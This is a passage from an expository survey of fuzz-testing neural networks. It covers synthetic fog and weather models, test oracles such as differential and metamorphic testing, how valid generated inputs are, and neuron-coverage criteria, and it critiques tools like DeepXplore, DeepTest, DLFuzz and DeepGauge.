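J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, and I is its brightness in fog. This is the usual notation for fog, so J is the clean image that the fault definition calls I. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance d in metres and on β, which sets how thick the fog is.

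Take a dark car with J = 0.2 at a distance of 50 metres, in fog with A = 0.9. With β = 0.02, t is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and the pixel becomes 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.63 ≈ 0.64. With β = 0.06, t is e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, and the pixel becomes about 0.87, which is almost the brightness of the fog. The same car at other distances looks like this:

| β | Visibility | Car at 10 m | Car at 50 m | Car at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
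| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, or 2.996/β. Fog by definition reduces visibility to less than 1 km, so β must be at least about 0.003. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used five values of β from 0.005 to 0.06 to add fog to Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in clear weather.

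A fuzzer can compute the distances and A once for each seed and then vary only β. The formula has a simple derivative,

dI/dβ = d·t·(A − J)

so a fuzzer with access to gradients can work out how a little more fog would change each pixel, and from that how it would change the logit. For the car at 50 metres, raising β by 0.001 brightens the pixel by about 0.013 when β is 0.02, but by less than 0.002 when β is 0.06. Equal steps in β therefore do less and less as the fog thickens.

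If a fuzzer adds fog to an image repeatedly, the cap on β has to cover the whole chain of mutations, as TensorFuzz's pixel limit does. Applying fog twice with the same A gives exactly the same image as applying it once with the two values of β added together, so three mutations with β = 0.02 have the same effect as one with β = 0.06.

If only β varies, trying twenty values on each image would cover the range fairly well. A guided search is more useful when fog is combined with other mutations.

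The formula requires a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record. Sakaridis and colleagues estimated distances from pairs of images taken by two side-by-side cameras. The raw estimates had large holes and errors, so they divided each image into small patches, treated each patch as a flat surface, and filled the holes using similar patches nearby. *SynFog* (2024) attributes holes and breaks in earlier synthetic fog to poor depth maps.

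Newer methods use a neural network that estimates distance from a single photograph. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, compared one such network, Depth Pro, with a method that fills in laser measurements. Depth Pro was less accurate within laser range, with a typical error of 3.9 metres against 1.9. They still chose Depth Pro because the other method placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away. In fog with β = 0.02, a sky at 45 metres would keep 41% of its light, so blue sky would show through above a road hidden by fog.

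The formula also assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that A is the same across the image, which generally holds only by day. Bright sunshine is also a problem because its sharp shadows remain under the fog. Sakaridis and colleagues limited their best set to overcast scenes in which the program had correctly taken A from the sky, which left only 550 of 3,475 images.

A deserves as much attention as β, because a fuzzer that varies β but keeps A at 0.9 never tests dark, grey fog. Mohamed and Huang measured A in over 2,000 real daytime fog images and settled on a range from 0.64 to 0.86, so the 0.9 in the example above is slightly too bright. With A = 0.64 and β = 0.06, the car at 50 metres has a brightness of 0.62 instead of 0.87.

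Many cars also carry LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Fog weakens the pulses and sends back false echoes. Mohamed and Huang derive the fog for both the camera and LiDAR from one visibility setting, because foggy images could not occur with a perfectly clear laser scan. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, also degrades the data from both sensors, at three fog densities.

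### Weather from a generative model

Nobody has an equally simple formula for a wet windscreen or a snow-covered road. DeepTest, an early tool for testing driving networks, simulates rain by drawing lines over the image. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that rain also wets the camera and blurs the picture, and that snow changes the road and the trees in different ways. They argued that if a test image looks wrong, a developer can't tell whether the network or the test is at fault.

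DeepRoad learns to turn sunny road images into snowy ones. It trains on a set of each, and the two sets don't have to show the same places. One network, an encoder, compresses a sunny image into a list of numbers describing the scene, and a second network, a generator, turns that list into a snowy image. A third network learns to distinguish generated snowy images from real ones, which trains the generator to produce realistic images. Training also requires an image translated to snow and back to match the original, so that the road stays where it was.

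Zhang and colleagues tested three steering networks from a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company. They counted the frames in which the steering angle changed by more than a set number of degrees when snow or rain appeared.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
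| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

In the generated rain, every Autumn error above 10° was also above 40°, which looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it doesn't use a recurrent network to draw on earlier frames. But Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent movement between frames, and DeepRoad changes each frame separately. If the generated rain flickers between frames, it would corrupt the flow in a way real rain might not, so some of these thousands of faults may come from the generator.

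DeepRoad also learned snow and rain from only one YouTube video each. It used 1,000 frames of a 29-minute video for snow and 1,000 frames of a video whose title begins "Rain on a car roof" for rain. Zhang and colleagues judged the generated images by eye and found them hard to distinguish from real ones.

For a fuzzer, the larger drawback is that this generator has no θ. It produces one snowy version of each image, so the search can't make the snow slightly heavier. Mohamed and Huang left generative models out of their comparison because such models generally lack explicit control of visibility. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded them too, because a model trained on one kind of scene may not suit another. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses the fog formula for fog and a generative model to turn day into night, which seems sensible.

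### Tight bounds or realistic weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference between adversarial noise and ordinary corruption into two formulas. For a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, they are

adversarial robustness: min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y)

corruption robustness: average over c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

Adversarial robustness measures performance under the worst small change δ within a budget b. Corruption robustness averages performance over corruptions c, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Fuzzing with a weather model falls between them because it looks for the worst case, but only among changes that resemble weather. Finding a fault in thick fog shows that the network can fail there, but not how often it will.

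Vekariya and colleagues do not use strict norm bounds because, they argue, such bounds suit adversarial noise and may rule out changes in lighting, weather and motion blur. The fog example supports this. Moderate fog moved the dark car from 0.2 to 0.64, a change of 0.44. Even the generous limit of 0.4 that Odena and Goodfellow used on handwritten digits would exclude that image, although the car is still visible. The same limit would allow an image with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by 0.4.

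Norm bounds are still worth keeping. A program can check one instantly, and if the bound is small enough, the right answer almost certainly hasn't changed, so nobody has to look at the image. Weather models lack this protection. When visibility is 50 metres, only 0.25% of the light from a car 100 metres away gets through the fog. Mohamed and Huang's foggy images keep all the original labels, even at that visibility. A tester who did the same would record a fault when the network missed a car that no human could see either.

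Robustness to adversarial noise and robustness to everyday perturbations are also related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial noise made networks considerably more stable under everyday perturbations, even though attackers had already found a way around it. Testing with small perturbation bounds may therefore be of some use for ordinary conditions such as fog, but it can't replace testing in those conditions.

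### Choosing the range of θ

Without a norm bound, the range of θ has to keep the images reasonable. Developers set this range by measurement, by looking at the images, or by following earlier work.

Fog is the easiest to measure, because β corresponds to a visibility in metres, but researchers disagree about what terms such as "heavy fog" mean. The construction-site dataset defines heavy fog as a visibility of 300 to 500 metres. Mohamed and Huang include only visibilities up to 300 metres, because they regard anything beyond that as mild haze that standard cameras can manage. A developer who tested only up to the dataset's heavy fog would miss all the fog that Mohamed and Huang consider a real challenge.

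Rain and snow have no such unit, so *CrowdCC* compares synthetic images with real ones from the same kind of scene. It measures appearance with two statistics for rain and two for snow, and each synthetic severity must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images. This keeps the weather typical, which suits a benchmark, but a tester looking for rare failures might care most about the tenth of real images above the upper limit.

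Lambertenghi and colleagues set their limits by eye. They increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. The advantage is that any failure within the range occurs on an image a person could still read. But the limits rely on the judgement of a few researchers, who knew what the original picture showed.

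Human judgements of realism may also be a poor guide to what matters for a network. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images, one from their method and one from an older dataset. In 440 judgements, the new fog was rated more realistic 93% of the time. The researchers then pre-trained object detectors on each kind of fog, using the same depth estimates for both, and fine-tuned them on real fog. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detectors scored 0.272 with the new fog and 0.279 with the old, a difference within the variation between runs.

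Many of the remaining studies choose the severity by convention, often using one of ImageNet-C's five levels. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied seven levels of the contrast corruption and found that the ranking of models can change from one level to another, so a test at one level may not identify the safest network at another.

### Do synthetic failures match real ones?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested the same networks on synthetic and real corruptions. The networks label every pixel of a street scene, and all were trained on Cityscapes. The synthetic corruptions were the 15 from ImageNet-C at severity 3. The real ones came from ACDC, a set of photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. If synthetic tests are a good guide, networks that do well on the ImageNet-C corruptions should also do well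 on ACDC.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, but that is too generous for anyone testing a particular condition. Better networks tend to do better on everything, which could produce much of the 0.759 correlation. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, and a correlation of 0.349 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between networks. The synthetic fog was the ImageNet-C kind, which ignores distance, so the result isn't evidence against the fog formula. The study also compares overall scores, so it doesn't show whether the scenes that fail in synthetic snow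 would fail in real snow.

Evidence on the fog formula comes mostly from training, which is a less direct test. If synthetic fog resembled real fog in the ways that matter to a network, training on it should help in real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues found that it did. They fine-tuned a network on 498 synthetic foggy images, and its score on 101 real ones rose from 34.9% to 37.8%. (The score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.)

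Mohamed and Huang used far more data and found no such benefit. They trained object detectors on about 270,000 Waymo driving images and tested them on 1,140 photographs of real fog. The detector trained on clear images scored 0.065, compared with 0.063 for the one trained on a single density of synthetic fog and 0.059 for the one trained on mixed densities. An older fog dataset also gave no improvement over clear images.

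These results are hard to reconcile, partly because the tasks differ. In the second study all three scores were very low, even without synthetic fog. The real photographs came from a different region and camera than the training images, which may have hidden any effect of the fog. The two studies give at best weak support for assuming that a system that fails in formula-generated fog would also fail in real fog. *FogDrive* recommends checking any result from its own simulated fog against real measurements.

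A noise model edits a picture after the camera has taken it, so it can't restore detail lost to a bad exposure. To study such effects, researchers print images and photograph them under different lights, but the results can depend on how they print and photograph the images. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed prints of 20 images from an existing benchmark, using five light levels and twelve classifier set-ups. With the camera on automatic exposure, average accuracy was 54% with small prints and 86% with larger ones. On the benchmark's own photographs of the same 20 images, it was 28%.

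The printing also changed which method performed better. On the original benchmark, Lens, which picks the exposure that makes the classifier most confident, beat automatic exposure by 21 percentage points. In all four of Yuan and colleagues' set-ups, automatic exposure was slightly ahead. Twenty images is a small sample, but these differences are large for something as incidental as print size. A mismatch between synthetic and real failures may therefore be partly due to how the real photographs were set up.

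## Recognising a wrong output without a labelled answer

Once a noise model has altered an image, the fuzzer needs a way to tell whether the network's answer is wrong. Testers call this check an oracle. For an image from a labelled dataset, the oracle is the label. But a fuzzer makes thousands of new images that nobody has labelled, which creates what testers call the oracle problem.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast a network with a square-root function. The function can raise an error when it receives a negative number, but a classifier of animal pictures that receives a picture of a car returns the name of an animal without an error. Labelling by hand is slow and sometimes hard even for experts. For example, Pei and colleagues note that a security professional will struggle to tell whether a program is malicious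 without running it.

Fuzzers therefore replace the label with something cheaper. Every substitute misses some errors, and most also raise false alarms.

### Comparing several networks

DeepXplore runs each input through several networks built for the same task. If one network classifies an image as a car and another as a face, at least one is wrong. This is differential testing, which *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls a pseudo-oracle because it stands in for a missing reference answer.

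DeepXplore starts from an unlabelled seed that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network j at random and uses gradients to change the input x so as to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and the sum runs over all the networks except j. The first two terms together increase when a change to x lowers network j's confidence in c while the others keep theirs. The last term is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet, so increasing it also moves the search towards new internal states. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these aims.

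Suppose three networks each assign a seed image a 0.9 probability of being a car, and λ₁ is 1. The first two terms come to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If darkening the image lowers the probability to 0.85 for two networks and 0.3 for the third, the total rises to 1.4. DeepXplore keeps darkening the image until the networks predict different classes, then moves on to another seed.

The user also restricts how the input may change. For images, DeepXplore can brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, cover one rectangle, or add many small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, it may only add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. This last restriction is particularly good because the right answer cannot change, since malware with an extra permission is still malware.

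Pei and colleagues tested DeepXplore on fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, using 2,000 seeds per run. The number of disagreements ranged from 789 for one malicious PDF detector to 2,000 for each of the three Android malware detectors. On average, DeepXplore found a disagreement about every second on a laptop.

In three runs on handwritten digits, turning on the neuron term reduced the number of disagreements the search found by 10 to 14% and raised the average distance between a generated image and its seed by 7 to 30%. Pei and colleagues call this distance "diversity", but it doesn't measure how much the generated images differ from each other. An image further from its seed is also more likely to have become unreadable.

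Differential testing misses any error that all the networks share. The toy steering network turns the wrong way once rain exceeds 0.075. Suppose a second network, trained on the same roads, keeps steering left until rain reaches 0.10. The oracle reports a fault between 0.075 and 0.10, where the two disagree, but not in heavier rain, where both wrongly steer right. If both networks changed direction at 0.075, the oracle would report no faults at any rain level.

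Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider it minor, since most networks are built and trained independently. Independence is doubtful in their own experiments, because the three networks for each task learned from the same dataset and often had closely related designs. If the dataset lacked a situation, none of the three would have trained on it.

DeepXplore measured how similar two networks can be before the method stops working. When the training sets of two copies of a small digit classifier differed by one image out of 60,000, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. With 100 different images it needed 616 steps on average, and with 10,000 it needed 257. Disagreement between networks is therefore of little use as an oracle to a developer who has only one network, or several near-copies of it.

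A disagreement between networks doesn't show which one is wrong. Pei and colleagues label new images for retraining by majority vote. If two of three networks make the same error, the image gets the wrong label, and retraining then teaches that error to the third network.

### Comparing an input with its own altered copy

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for a second network. It changes an image too slightly for a person to notice and checks whether the network still assigns it the same class. If two images look identical but get different classes, at least one of those classes is wrong.

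The search resembles DeepXplore's. It raises the network's confidence in the four next most likely classes, lowers its confidence in the original class, and tries to activate ten chosen neurons at the same time.

Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on six image classifiers, using 20 starting images for each. DLFuzz produced over four times as many misclassified images on average, with changes about 90% smaller. It took 20% less time per image overall, although it was slower on the largest network. The difference in counts exaggerates DLFuzz's advantage, because DeepXplore leaves a starting image after one success, whereas DLFuzz can collect several failures from the same image.

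Making only small changes to the input keeps false alarms rare. Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 images that DLFuzz produced and found none whose content had changed. But Riccio and Tonella consider such tools more relevant to security testing, because a camera would seldom record the kind of noise they add.

This oracle also relies on the network being right about the clean image. For example, a clean image with x₁ = 0.70 and x₂ = 0.30 might show a road that bends left. The toy network computes h₁ = 0.40, h₂ = 0 and z = −0.10, so the car wrongly steers right. Rain darkens both halves equally, so h₁ and h₂ don't change, and the car still steers right at every density up to 0.30. The oracle reports no fault because the answers all agree.

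If a network is right 90% of the time and the fuzzer draws its seeds at random, one seed in ten starts with an error like this. Using only seeds that the network gets right, as DeepHunter does, avoids the problem. This requires labels for the seeds, but a developer who has a test set already has them. In that case, doing without labels, as DLFuzz does, saves little work and weakens the oracle.

### Metamorphic relations

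A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should respond when the input changes in a known way. Zhang and colleagues, who built DeepRoad, write it as

p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)) for every input i

where p is the program, f_I changes the input and f_O makes the matching change to the output. Their example is the sine function. Whatever the value of sin(x), sin(−x) must be −sin(x), so a tester can check a program without knowing any sines.

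A program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong. If it returns 0.6 for sin(0.5) and −0.6 for sin(−0.5), it passes, although the correct values are about 0.48 and −0.48.

DLFuzz uses the simplest relation, in which f_O leaves the output unchanged. In other relations, the output should change. For example, if a tester mirrors a photograph of an empty road, the steering angle should stay the same size but switch direction. This relation does not hold if the photograph includes traffic, because mirroring puts the cars on the wrong side of the road.

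A check on steering angles also needs a tolerance, because more than one angle is safe. Suppose the rule allows the angles for the clean image and the rainy one to differ by up to 5 degrees. On a wide, gentle bend where a human driver steered 10 degrees, the network steers 7 degrees on the clean image and 13 on the rainy one. The difference is 6 degrees, so the oracle reports a fault, although both angles are within 3 degrees of the human's and would keep the car in its lane. On a narrow mountain bend, a change from 20 degrees to 16 passes the check but might put the car into the barrier.

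Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tried to set the tolerance less arbitrarily. They tested three steering networks from the Udacity competition, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, with nine changes: brightness, contrast, blur, fog, rain, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation. An altered image passes if

(human angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the clean images, and λ sets how strict the rule is. The human angle is the one the driver chose for the seed, so this rule does need a label for each seed, but it can catch a network that is consistently wrong. It can't distinguish an error caused by the rain from one the network also makes in the dry.

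DeepTest scales steering angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, the largest angle in the data. If its error figures use the same scale, Chauffeur's MSE of 0.06 gives the tolerances in the table below. The other columns count the faults DeepTest reported across all three networks.

| λ | Tolerance for Chauffeur | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
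| 5 | 14° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 19° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Tian and colleagues use λ = 5 for their main result of 6,339 faults. The table shows how much that number depends on λ. The rule also allows the least accurate network the largest error. Epoch's MSE was 0.10, so at λ = 5 it could be almost 18 degrees off before DeepTest reported a fault.

A large rotation can change the correct steering angle, so Tian and colleagues excluded any setting of a simple image change, such as a degree of rotation, that moved the network's average error too far from its error on clean images (by more than 0.03 in the table). This removes many false alarms, but it can also remove real weaknesses. If a slight blur causes large steering errors on nearly every road, the average error rises and the filter discards the blur, even though a human could still see where to steer.

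Tian and colleagues then checked the 6,339 reported faults by eye and judged 130, or 2%, to be false alarms. The rate was 8% for simple changes and below 1% for fog. The low overall rate depends heavily on the fog faults of one network, Rambo, which accounted for 4,112 of the 4,448. They describe the check as subjective, and it covered only images that DeepTest had reported, so it gives no estimate of how many errors the tolerance let through.

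### Crashes, invalid numbers and written rules

A tester can recognise a crash or an invalid number as a fault without comparing it to anything, so TensorFuzz had a clear oracle when it searched for numerical errors. This check misses ordinary wrong predictions, because the program finishes normally.

An error message doesn't always indicate a bug, because a library is working correctly when it rejects an invalid input, such as one with the wrong shape. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that only 29.1% of the inputs from an existing generator for PyTorch and TensorFlow passed the libraries' own validity checks. A tester who counted every exception as a bug would therefore get mostly false alarms. Filtering the inputs with a trained classifier raised the share that passed to 60.7%.

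Developers can also write down what the system must or must not do. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists explicit safety properties as one source of oracles, alongside metamorphic and differential testing. A rule might forbid a car from accelerating when an obstacle is ten metres ahead, and in a simulator the obvious rule is that the car must not collide with anything. Such a rule catches an error even if every available network makes it on both clean and altered images.

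A complete specification is hard to write. Tian and colleagues argue that one for a driving network would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. In practice, developers write a few rules, and the oracle misses any error those rules don't cover.

Of the 125 studies on fuzzing AI systems published by February 2026, 44 use specification-based oracles, which include safety rules and metamorphic relations. Differential oracles appear in 35 studies, 26 look for crashes or exceptions, and 25 look for inconsistencies such as a prediction that changes under a small perturbation, with some studies using more than one kind. Only 14 studies compare several models, as DeepXplore does. Many of the other differential oracles compare different implementations of the same computation, which should give the same answers.

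### Valid inputs and preserved labels

Apart from crash checks, most of these oracles depend on the altered image still being recognisable and the right answer staying the same. If either condition fails, the output flagged as wrong is not a fault.

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input can look unrealistic, as when a crudely edited photograph of a dog looks fake but still plainly shows a dog. It can also have a different label from the original, as when a fuzzer rotates a 6 into a 9.

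Riccio and Tonella tested how often this happens with five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers from which a generative network draws an image. DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector drawing and moves its control points. Riccio and Tonella altered DeepXplore to look for mistakes by a single network, so their results apply to its images but not to its differential oracle.

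Each tool produced 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 100 of house numbers (SVHN). All except DeepJanus also produced 20 from ImageNet. Every seed was an image of the digit 5 or, for ImageNet, of a pizza. The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, showed each image to two of them, and dropped any image whose validity they disagreed on. In the table, "kept" is the share of valid images that still had the seed's label.

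| Generator | MNIST valid | MNIST kept | SVHN valid | SVHN kept | ImageNet valid | ImageNet kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

An image is a true fault only if it passes both tests, so the share of true faults is the product of the two percentages. For Sinvad on house numbers, only about 8% of the apparent faults were true faults, even though most of the images looked like valid house numbers.

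DLFuzz's figures for MNIST and ImageNet support its creators' own check, which covered the same two datasets. On SVHN, only about half of its apparent faults were real. Invisible changes are very unlikely to have turned so many digits into others, so the seeds may be part of the problem. SVHN images are small and often blurred, and people may misread the originals too. Showing the same people unaltered images would separate the effect of the changes from that of the seeds.

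Fuzzing also makes this problem more likely, because a fuzzer looks for any change that alters the output, and the surest way to alter a good network's output is to turn the digit into a different one. In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella found that error-triggering images are more likely to be invalid when the network under test is good than when it is poor. Fault counts therefore need more checking as networks improve.

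### Can a program check validity?

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on the same data as the classifier, and the validators treat an image as invalid if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly.

The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, but some results were very poor. DeepXplore produced 75 digit images that people judged valid and 18 that they judged invalid. DAIV rejected 65 of the valid images and SelfOracle rejected 60, while both accepted all 18 invalid ones. MNIST digits have a plain black background, which DeepXplore often makes slightly grey. This hardly affects how people read the digit, but it makes the image unlike anything in the training data.

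On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including those from Sinvad that people saw as meaningless patchworks, so their 87% accuracy there only reflects the share of images that were valid. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed, which was the larger problem on house numbers.

For pixel changes, Riccio and Tonella suggest capping the total distance from the seed, an option that TensorFuzz already offered.

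### Later attempts to keep images valid

Newer generative models produce better images, but that only partly solves the problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares a variational autoencoder with a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. A GAN's generator is trained against a second network that detects fakes, as DeepRoad's was. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step.

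The researchers used the same search for all three and asked 364 people to judge the misclassified images. For searches that took large steps, the table gives the number of images that two people confirmed as valid with the intended label, out of all those misclassified.

| Dataset | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
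| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

More than half of the apparent faults were confirmed in only four of the fifteen cases. The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits. The GAN and the diffusion model have no labelled original to start from. The label is the class the program specified, and the search goes ahead if the classifier under test predicts that class.

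Smaller steps helped in some cases. On house numbers, the diffusion model's confirmed faults rose from 4 of 95 to 15 of 66. But on handwritten digits, the autoencoder with small steps produced only four misclassified images from 99 usable seeds, and only two of those were confirmed. Maryam and colleagues relied on people throughout because automatic validators overlook label changes.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) limits how far the generator's internal numbers can move from typical values. In a small check on MNIST, two assessors confirmed 44% of 25 images generated without this limit and 80% of those generated at the best setting. A tighter limit also makes the images more alike, so a developer who sets it too low may exclude the unusual inputs that the search was meant to find.

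People don't always agree on what an image shows, and Riccio and Tonella dropped about a quarter to a third of the SVHN images for this reason. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) instead lets people answer "unsure" and reports the share of such images as an ambiguity score, separately from realism and label preservation. This seems better, because when people cannot tell whether a digit is a 5 or a 6, neither answer from the network is clearly a fault.

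## Coverage criteria: which internal states count as explored

When an altered input passes the oracle's check, the fuzzer still has to decide whether to keep it. TensorFuzz keeps an input if its activations are far enough from those already stored. Most other tools use a coverage criterion, which divides a network's possible behaviour into states and measures how many of them the tests have reached.

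*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on this kind of testing. It describes the approach as assuming that tests which reach more of a network's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors. Each criterion defines a state in its own way. Part of the definition usually comes from the training data, and the developer supplies the rest.

### Neurons above a threshold

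Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore, is the share of neurons that at least one test drives above a threshold t. Suppose two tests produce these scaled activations in four neurons:

| | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

With t = 0.5, the tests cover n₁ and n₂, so coverage is 50%. With t = 0.25, they also cover n₄, and coverage is 75%.

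The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" tests where it should have "at least one". Read literally, it would give these two tests 0% coverage at t = 0.5 and 25% at t = 0.25, and adding tests could never raise the score. This is presumably a slip, since the paper's experiments use "at least one".

The developer sets t rather than deriving it from the training data. Pei and colleagues used 0 for their main searches, 0.25 when measuring diversity, and 0.75 when comparing neuron coverage with code coverage.

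They also scaled the activations in some networks by subtracting the lowest activation in a layer and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The most active neuron in each layer then scores 1 on every input, and the least active scores 0. In the toy steering network, this turns the two hidden activations into (1, 0) at every density of rain in the table, so rain never changes the coverage. Without scaling, and with t = 0, the clean image already activates both neurons, so coverage starts at 100%. Either way, the fuzzer discards the lightly rained-on image it needed to find the fault, because the fault comes with a falling activation and neuron coverage registers only rises.

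A network with two hidden neurons is an extreme case, but larger networks can also run out of uncovered neurons. DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage on handwritten digits from nine seeds, after Pei and colleagues excluded the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. Once every counted neuron is covered, the criterion can no longer guide the search.

The best evidence for neuron coverage in the DeepXplore paper is a comparison of 200 pairs of digit images on a network with 268 neurons, though it didn't measure errors. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit had 74 activated neurons in common, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. So the set of activated neurons depends on what the image shows, although more than half of it stays the same when the digit changes.

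### Ranges taken from the training data

A single threshold treats activations of 0.3 and 0.9 alike if both are above it. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer divisions. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of every neuron. For k-multisection neuron coverage, they split each neuron's range into k equal sections and count how many the tests have reached:

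k-multisection coverage = sections reached / (k × number of neurons)

If a neuron has a training range of 0 to 10 and k = 5, each section is 2 wide. Tests with activations of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach the first section once and the second twice, so coverage is 2/5, or 40%. A fourth test at 9 would raise it to 60%.

An activation of 12 would add nothing, because it lies outside the neuron's training range. Ma and colleagues count such values separately. Each neuron has two corner regions, one below its training range and one above, and neuron boundary coverage is the share of these regions that the tests have reached. The test at 12 reaches one of this neuron's two regions, for a boundary coverage of 50%. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions, so here it would be 100%. A ReLU neuron's output can't fall below 0, so no test can raise its boundary coverage above 50%.

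The developer chooses k, and in the toy network this can determine whether the fuzzer finds the fault. Suppose the training images produced values of h₂ from 0 to 1, and rain of 0.05 lowers h₂ from 0.20 to 0.10. With k = 4, each section is 0.25 wide and both values fall in the lowest one, so the fuzzer drops the rainy image. With k = 8, each section is 0.125 wide and the rainy image falls in a new one, so the fuzzer keeps it and can go on to find the fault.

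The reported percentages depend just as much on such choices. On LeNet-4, the MNIST test images covered 70.4% of the sections with k = 1,000 and 39.7% with k = 10,000. When Ma and colleagues widened the training range by half a standard deviation at each end before counting corner regions, boundary coverage on the same network fell from 9.1% to 0.7%.

Ma and colleagues then added adversarial images to the test set, and coverage rose. Images from one attack raised it from 39.7% to 52.3%. This suggests that adversarial images reach new states, but the test set also doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 images, and adding images of any kind can raise this measure but never lower it. A control with 10,000 more ordinary digits would have shown how much of the increase came from the attack.

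*DeepGauge* also defines two criteria based on the most active neurons in each layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. The other criterion counts the different patterns these top neurons form across layers. On ImageNet, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns, even with k = 1. The count is then little more than a count of images, and a fuzzer that used it would keep almost every input.

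### Combinations of neurons

Some criteria require neurons to change together. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines sign-sign coverage for pairs of tests. Between the two tests, a neuron and one in the next layer must both change sign while the other neurons in their layers keep theirs. In the toy network, a clean image and one with rain of 0.12 would meet this condition for h₂ and the output. The sum inside h₂ goes from 0.20 to −0.04, h₁ stays at 0.40, and z goes from 0.30 to −0.10.

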